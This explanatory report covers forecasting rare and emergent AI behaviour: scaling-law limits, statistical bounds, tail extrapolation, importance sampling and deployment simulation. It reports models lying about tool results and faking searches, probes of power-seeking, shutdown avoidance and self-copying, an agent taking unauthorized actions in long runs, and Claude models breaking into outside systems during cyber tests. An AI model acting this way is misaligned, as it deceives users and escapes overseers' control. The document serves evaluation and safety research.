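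The benefit of some improvements also depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design saves about 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A developer who tested the design only in small runs might reject it.

### Why loss does not predict test scores

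OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) described one of the method's successes: OpenAI had predicted the model's final loss from far smaller training runs. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that OpenAI also wanted to know a model's capabilities before training, because that would help with decisions about safety and deployment. Capabilities have proved much harder to predict than loss.

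A larger model's test scores are hard to predict from smaller models partly because many tests give credit only above a threshold. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is correct. If the tokens are independent, a model that gets each one right 50% of the time will score 0.1%. At 70% it will score 3%, at 90% 35%, and at 95% 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Researchers call this emergence. A finer score, such as the share of correct tokens, removes some of these jumps but not all of them.

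To forecast a larger model's score on a multiple-choice test, a developer would have to predict the probabilities it will give the wrong answers as well as the correct one. For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the same two answers 20% and 25%. It gives the correct answer a higher probability than the small model did, but it gets the question wrong.

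Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this reduces predictability, using five families of AI models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between compute and the models' results. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer with the wrong options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

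### Scores that fall and recover

McKenzie and colleagues (2023) documented tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Wei and colleagues (2023) then described U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls as models grow but recovers as they grow further.

Suppose a test requires models to repeat a famous saying with its last word changed. A small model passes by copying the words in front of it. A medium-sized model has memorized the saying, so it gives the original ending and fails. A large model has also memorized it but follows the instruction and passes. A developer who had tested only the small and medium-sized models would predict that the large one would fail. A developer who had tested only the medium-sized and large models might predict steady improvement from the smallest size up. Neither could find the turning point by fitting their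 data more closely.

### How often scores follow a predictable curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related test scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit the usual formula on only 18 of the tasks (39%). Scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

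The 39% is not the chance that a forecast about a new task will succeed, because these were established public benchmarks and details of the experiment changed the results. Scores on the CommonsenseQA benchmark rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a yes-or-no question test, showed no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. Averaging over dozens of benchmarks can give a clearer trend than any single task, but an average is little help to someone worried about one ability.

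Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change how training datasets compare. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two datasets by plotting their scores on a question-answering test against their loss. One dataset looked better when they measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code.

Loss is more reliable for comparing models trained on the same data. Work that Lourie and colleagues cite found that such models have about the same abilities at the same loss, even when they differ in size or design. So a developer can use loss to decide which of two designs is more efficient without knowing what either can do at a given loss.

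### The break in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which contains the company's record of pretraining loss, which he called log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

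Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

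A developer who fitted a line to these data at the end of 2025 would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 by late November 2026, but the later slope implies a fall of about 0.12. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in late 2025, differed little in pretraining. A line with the old slope, starting from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023, would not have reached 0.76 until about the start of 2030.

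Using a scaling law and assuming steady growth in compute would not have helped. If compute grows by the same factor every year, L − E shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the formula predicts a gradual slowdown, with the loss falling less each year than the year before. In the worked example, successive hundredfold increases in compute reduce the loss by 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

But the break doesn't show that scaling laws failed, because Cotra and Denain plotted loss against release date, not compute. If OpenAI sharply increased its compute or changed its training recipe, it could have predicted the new losses well from its own small runs, while an outsider with only the dates could not.

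gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, argues for this kind of explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model finished in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied the accumulated research and used compute it already had. The burst would then be partly a one-off, and extending the new slope would be as risky as extending the old one.

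Anthropic's data give this some support. Techkoll reports that its models' loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear, partly because their loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The comparison is rough because the two companies measured loss on different data.

The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be partly an artifact, as Ord has suggested. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of held-out code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and exaggerated the break. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the whole pattern is an artifact, and a tokenizer change in 2024 would not by itself explain a steep fall in 2026.

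### Ability without lower loss

Two broad indices of AI capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in early 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that using them better can raise test scores even when loss barely changes.

The largest gains outside pretraining have come from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. For models whose weights anyone can download, Ivanov (2026) estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the capability of the leading open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. A forecast based only on loss would have missed the gains made at a fixed loss.

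This matters for policy because Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that he acknowledged several difficulties, including gains made outside pretraining and the unknown floor (E in the formula). They add that developers could game a limit on loss.

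OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and three years at the old one. Even if the predicted date were correct, we still wouldn't know what those capabilities are. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

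### Predicting undesired behavior

Loss is a poor guide to whether a larger model will deceive its users or help with dangerous requests. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so two models with the same loss could behave very differently.

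The developer could instead measure the behavior directly in a series of smaller models, but a low rate may only mean that those models lack the skill. Suppose a model attempts some form of sabotage in 1% of runs, and the sabotage takes ten steps. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it will succeed in about 3 runs in 10,000. A larger model that makes as many attempts but gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60. An evaluator who counts only successes would see a twentyfold increase in sabotage, even though the larger model is no more inclined to attempt it. Counting attempts separately would help if the evaluator can recognize the failed ones.

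Attempts at sabotage may not change smoothly with model size either. A small model might not understand that sabotage would help it finish its task, while a larger one might understand this and try it. An even larger model might try it less because it better understands what its developer wants. Lourie, Hu and Cho's 39% comes from established benchmarks, not from rates of misconduct, so it can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are.

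A fair test would copy the design Lourie and colleagues used for loss. The developer would give every model in a family the same kind of training after pretraining, fit a curve to the smaller models' misconduct rates, and record a prediction for the largest model before testing it. A correct prediction would support using the curve for the next model in that family. The support would be much weaker for a model with new training data or a different kind of reinforcement learning, and developers often change both between releases.

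## Predicting rare behavior across billions of uses

A developer who tests a finished AI model doesn't have to predict how its behavior changes with size, but still has to predict failures too rare to show up in testing. A test suite has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular assistant answers billions. A failure that happens once in a million conversations will probably not appear in 10,000 tests, but it will happen about a thousand times in a billion conversations.

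### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an AI model fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

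For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

This is why there could still have been 300,000 dangerous answers in the earlier example after 10,000 clean tests, which only bounded the failure rate at 0.03%. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

Drug companies use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. The rule gives an upper bound, which can be far above the true rate. If nobody in a trial of 1,500 patients had a stroke, the upper bound on the risk is 1 in 500, however rare strokes are.

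*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight public suites of harmful requests. A clean record on the 520 prompts of AdvBench puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A clean record on the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, lowers the bound to 0.14%, which allows up to 1.4 million failures in a billion uses. An AI model that fails once in 1,000 uses would have a 73% chance of a clean record on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

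Developers sometimes publish a failure rate of 0% without the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the true rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that without a rounding rule, 0% may not mean zero failures. A rate rounded to 0.0% could be anything below 0.05%, which is up to 500,000 failures in a billion uses.

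### When the bound holds

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the conditions for this kind of calculation. The tests must be independent draws from the same distribution as the real uses, the system must stay the same, and the judge must assess responses accurately. Two people can see different failure rates from the same program because one often enters inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. A failure-rate bound from customer-support questions therefore doesn't apply to people asking for medical advice.

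Many safety suites deliberately use difficult prompts, which helps developers find faults but doesn't show how often users will run into them. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

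Tests that resemble each other also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose a developer writes 100 requests and rewords each in 100 ways, making 10,000 tests. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the developer has only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

Rewording a request often greatly changes the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reworded each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the AI models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The developer then has to estimate the number of independent tests, which is somewhere between 100 and 10,000.

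### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT prompts when it answered each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each prompt, 74% of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer. Recording a single pass or fail for each prompt misses these small probabilities of harm.

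Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used them to predict failures that had not yet happened in testing. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts from the same source as the prompts in deployment. For each one, estimate p, the probability that the AI model's response shows the behavior.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
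3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts with scores above ψ.
4. Among n prompts, the worst should be about as extreme as one prompt in n. Setting S = 1/n gives its predicted score, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

S is a survival function with the risk score in place of time. If ln S falls in a straight line as the score rises, the hazard is constant, so the method in effect fits an exponential curve to the tail alone. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel type, which gives a straight line for ln S in the tail.

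For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. A line through just these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

| Number of prompts | Probability of failure on the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (from the tests) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (from the tests) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
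| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each test prompt would almost certainly see no failures, but should expect a deployment of a million prompts to include one whose answers fail about 7% of the time.

The same line can predict how many prompts will have a failure probability above a chosen level. It can also predict the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of failure on prompt i. That chance can be high even if every prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. With a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it is 63%.

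### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts about each substance. The researchers fitted the line using 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and predicted the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal, and predicted the worst score from its tail.

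| | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst prompt | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Worst-prompt forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 orders of magnitude | 4.04 |
| Average error for the chance of any failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 |

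The extreme value forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. Many of these errors probably matter little, because the true probabilities were often tiny.

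Most of these results concern the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and varied its standing instructions. Their method's average error in forecasting the worst probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts matter most when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the log-normal method.

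The largest deployments in these experiments had 500,000 prompts, and the largest used for worst-prompt forecasts had 90,000. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems too optimistic to me, because a billion is about 10,000 times 90,000, and the forecast would depend on the tail keeping its shape across that untested range.

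Even short extrapolations can fail on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They predicted the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven AI models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues got their prompts for each substance from a single instruction to a single AI model, so those prompts were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

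Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast's error to random noise in the highest scores, curvature in the tail, and kinds of prompt that the test set lacks. The noise usually makes the forecast too high, and curvature can make it too high or too low. A missing kind of prompt makes it too low, and fitting the other prompts more carefully doesn't correct this. If one prompt in a hundred million belongs to a dangerous kind, a million test prompts have a 99% chance of including none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred.

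Angell and colleagues reported accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but they appear to have randomly split the rewordings of their 309 requests between a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every request would then have had versions in both sets, so their experiment provides little evidence about how accurate the forecasts would be for new kinds of request.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training AI models so that their tails are easier to extrapolate. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 60 and 14 and also lowered the worst risk. But a model can become more predictable by failing more often. When they left out their usual safeguard while training a model to protect a password, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of leaking it rose from about 11% to over 50%.

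### Measuring failures where they are common

Developers can also study a less safe version of an AI model, on which failures are common, and correct for the difference. One way to do this is importance sampling. The developer samples k responses from the less safe version and calculates

estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if response xᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of that response under the original and the less safe version. If the less safe version fails in 100 of 500 responses, and each of those failures is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 100/(500 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000. Sampling directly from the original would take 10,000 responses on average to find one failure.

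Researchers have used importance sampling on language models for several years. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared it with extrapolating from the scores a model gives to possible outputs, and importance sampling did better. Angell and colleagues then applied it to full responses from five small open models. Using less safe versions of the models, which they created by changing internal activations, they matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

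Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, proposed moving gradually between the two versions instead. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and they mixed the logits of both versions:

mixed logit = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe version.

At α = 0 the model is the less safe version, and at α = 1 it is the original. In experiments, once the failure rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α increased. A developer can therefore measure the rate at low values of α and extend the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 20% at α = 0.4 and 2% at α = 0.6, extending the line gives a predicted rate of 0.02% for the original.

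Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it that no longer refuses harmful requests. They took requests that the original had refused 100 times out of 100 and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched the performance of direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs.

However, this test measures ranking, and they gave no error for the estimated rates themselves. Estimates that were ten times too high for every request would still rank the requests perfectly. Their method also beat importance sampling, but they used the less safe version without tuning it, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs to make the estimates more precise.

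Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured the error of a closely related method. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then gradually reversed the effect of that training on its token probabilities until it often wrote insecure code. They measured the failure rate at only one point on this path, and estimated the slope from how the probability of each sampled failure changed along the path. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

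Each measurement required checking 1,024 responses, compared with up to hundreds of thousands for direct sampling. The method also needs unchecked responses to choose the point, so in total it sampled nearly as many responses as a tuned version of importance sampling. Compared with that version, it mainly reduced the number of responses to check.

The table shows four of the results for longer pieces of code, where 1 would be a perfect estimate. The second column gives the share of the target model's failures that also appeared among the less safe version's failures.

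| Failure rate from direct counts | Failures also seen in the less safe version | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 290 in 10,000 | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

Importance sampling was more accurate when the less safe version made the same mistakes as the target. When it made different ones, the importance sampling estimate could be off by a factor of almost 80. Extrapolation did better in those cases, but it can also fail. A reader commenting on Pernice and Aranguri's post imagined an AI model that calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and "numbskull" once in a million. If the less safe version produces only "numbskull", the extrapolation will miss most of the insults and put the rate at about one in a million.

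These researchers estimated failure rates on prompts they had already chosen, except for Wu and Hilton, who applied importance sampling to the prompts. To predict failures across a deployment, a developer still has to know which prompts users will send. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) also applied importance sampling to prompts, and estimated failure rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) calculated a small probability as the product of larger ones, each for a more severe level of the behavior. If one prompt in ten reaches the first of five levels, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the fifth is 1 in 100,000. But the researchers generated their prompts artificially and warn against reading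 the results as failure rates in deployment.

### When the classifier makes more mistakes than the AI model

Developers usually use another AI model to classify responses as safe or harmful. Suppose an AI model fails once in a million responses and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. Among a million responses, the classifier will flag about 100 harmless ones and one real failure, so the estimated failure rate will be about 100 times too high. Missed failures make the estimate too low. If the classifier catches only 60% of failures and flags none of n responses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(0.6n), or 5/n, rather than 3/n.

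False alarms can distort importance sampling estimates even more. In the example with 500 responses, the 100 real failures each have a weight of 1/2,000, for a total of 0.05. A harmless response has a weight of about 1.25, because the original gives harmless responses nearly 100% of the time and the less safe version only 80%. Wrongly flagging one harmless response therefore raises the total to about 1.30, 26 times the correct value.

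False alarms affect extrapolation less, since the developer measures the failure rate where real failures are common. But a classifier that can't recognize a subtle kind of failure will miss it in every version of the AI model. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying code, which they could check with other software.

### Adaptive users and real deployments

These methods treat uses as independent draws from a fixed source, but attackers learn from each attempt. If a prompt that appears once in a hundred million conversations works, someone may post it online and thousands of people may copy it. Its frequency in the tests is then a poor estimate of its frequency in use. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt.

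They also checked their forecasts against larger sets of prompts they had generated themselves, not against real deployments. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by contrast, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with what happened after OpenAI released its models. They replayed real conversations with each new model to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

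The largest error in predicting GPT-5.4's behavior was a factor of 21. The researchers predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

These predictions came from counting failures directly, so they don't test whether anyone can extrapolate from the tail of a distribution to much rarer events. For new kinds of misbehavior, the detection threshold was about 0.003%, or 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

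Real use may be the first sample large enough to reveal failures that rare. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among users' prompts after release and updating the forecast as more prompts arrive. This could warn the developer if that probability rises gradually, but probably not if a new kind of prompt causes a failure the first time someone tries it.

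## Predicting behavior in conditions the tests did not reproduce

More tests of the same kind reduce a developer's sampling error, but not the difference between test conditions and real use. An AI model might fail in 0.1% of test conversations but 0.5% of real ones because real users write longer and messier requests. A million tests would then give an estimate very close to 0.1%, and the developer couldn't tell from the results that the real rate was higher. Similarly, some drugs do worse in ordinary medical practice than in trials.

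How the developer can address the gap depends on its cause. If users send the same kinds of requests as the tests contain, but in different proportions, the developer can correct for the difference with simple arithmetic. But if the released model has tools it lacked in testing, its mistakes have real consequences, or it works for days instead of minutes, there may be no test results for those conditions to correct.

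### Reweighting the test results

To correct for a different mix of requests, the developer divides them into categories and weights each category's failure rate by its share of real use:

failure rate in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here wₖ is the share of real conversations in category k and rₖ is the failure rate in the tests of that category. Suppose a developer has run 10,000 tests of an assistant:

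| Category | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of tests | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% | 60% | 20% |
| Writing | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 30% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 10% | 30% |

The assistant failed 32 times in 10,000 tests, or 0.32%. Weighting the results to match real use gives an estimate of 0.02% + 0.10% + 0.60% = 0.72%, more than twice as high. Most of that estimate depends on 20 medical failures. Given chance variation in that count alone, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1%. More medical tests would narrow the range.

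The method assumes that each category has the same failure rate in testing as in use. That would be wrong if the medical tests were exam questions and the medical questions in use came from worried parents. Narrower categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer tests in each.

Now suppose the developer lets the assistant make payments, and 5% of real conversations use this feature. The other categories shrink in proportion, so the failure rate in use becomes 0.95 × 0.72% + 0.05r, where r is the failure rate for payments. No test has involved a payment, so r could be anything.

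| Failure rate for payments | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68% |
| 10% | 1.18% |
| 100% | 5.68% |

A program that drops the empty category and rescales the rest would report 0.72%, which assumes that payments go wrong as often as the other categories do on average. Another million coding tests wouldn't show whether that's true, so the developer has to test payments or find some other reason to think that r is low. The same applies to week-long runs if every test lasted an hour.

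### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast misbehavior rates with Deployment Simulation, a method that needs no weights because it starts from real conversations. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The model OpenAI was considering releasing then wrote the next response. An automated audit searched these responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and another AI model graded them for known kinds. The share of responses the grader flagged was the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked real responses.

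The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast the behavior of each of the last three from conversations with its predecessor. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

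The paper's most prominent figure is 92%, the share of cases in which the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. The simulation made 27 predictions, covering nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and harassment, over three releases. The 92% is based on the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

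A developer can't know before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the usual test in 16 (59%). The 92% also leaves out deceptive behavior, such as lying about a tool's results, because the usual test didn't cover it. When the researchers included every kind of misbehavior they tracked, accuracy for the larger changes was 84%.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error of the forecast rates at a factor of 1.5. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

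| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation did impressively well in the first row, where lying about tools more than tripled and it predicted almost exactly that increase. In the last two rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming no change. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but selecting cases where rates changed puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage.

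Most of the largest errors, including the calculator error described earlier, came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which ruled out changes in what users asked as the cause. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the mix of conversations mattered less than one might expect.

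Results from public data support the same conclusion. The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations that people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Outside evaluators could therefore make rough forecasts without access to a company's records.

This evidence covers ordinary chat between consecutive releases, when users and tools changed little. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's programming interface. It simulated only one response at a time, so it couldn't show how a user and a new model might influence each other for the worse over a long conversation. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work if a model gained substantially new abilities to act. The method also can't assess very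 rare failures, and to detect some kinds of deception, the grader has to rely on the model's written reasoning.

Agents are harder to simulate because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return, and letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another AI model generate the tool results instead, using about 120,000 runs in which its staff had given work to a coding agent. At first, a classifier shown a real run and a simulated one picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only services.

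OpenAI's safety reports for new models now include forecasts of how the model will behave in ChatGPT and in internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehavior as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff had already thought these tasks suitable for an agent, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave on work they had not yet tried to hand over.

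### Runs longer than the tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which longer runs led to new behavior. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model built to work by itself for very long periods. It paused access after the model took actions that users had not authorized and that tests before deployment had not shown.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying, in one case for about an hour. A test that ended after half an hour would have shown no problem. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Running more short tests would not reveal either problem, because both appear only after a run has gone on for some time.

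OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen, and concluded that tests should match the distribution of tasks and the length of runs in real use. It trained the model to keep track of instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious cases in the first several weeks.

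This is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no rates, and replaying known failures is an easier test than encountering unknown ones. The model also doesn't always misbehave again in a replay, so some of the improvement could be chance. The most useful evidence came from the limited release, which put the model in real conditions while a small number of people could still stop it.

### Agents that acted on real systems during tests

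In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Very few of those transcripts can have come from runs that put a model in the same position, so dividing seven by 481 million would give a reassuring but meaningless failure rate.

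Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misbehavior this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so this category, like payments in the example above, had no test cases. Anthropic has since added such tests and thinks other gaps probably remain.

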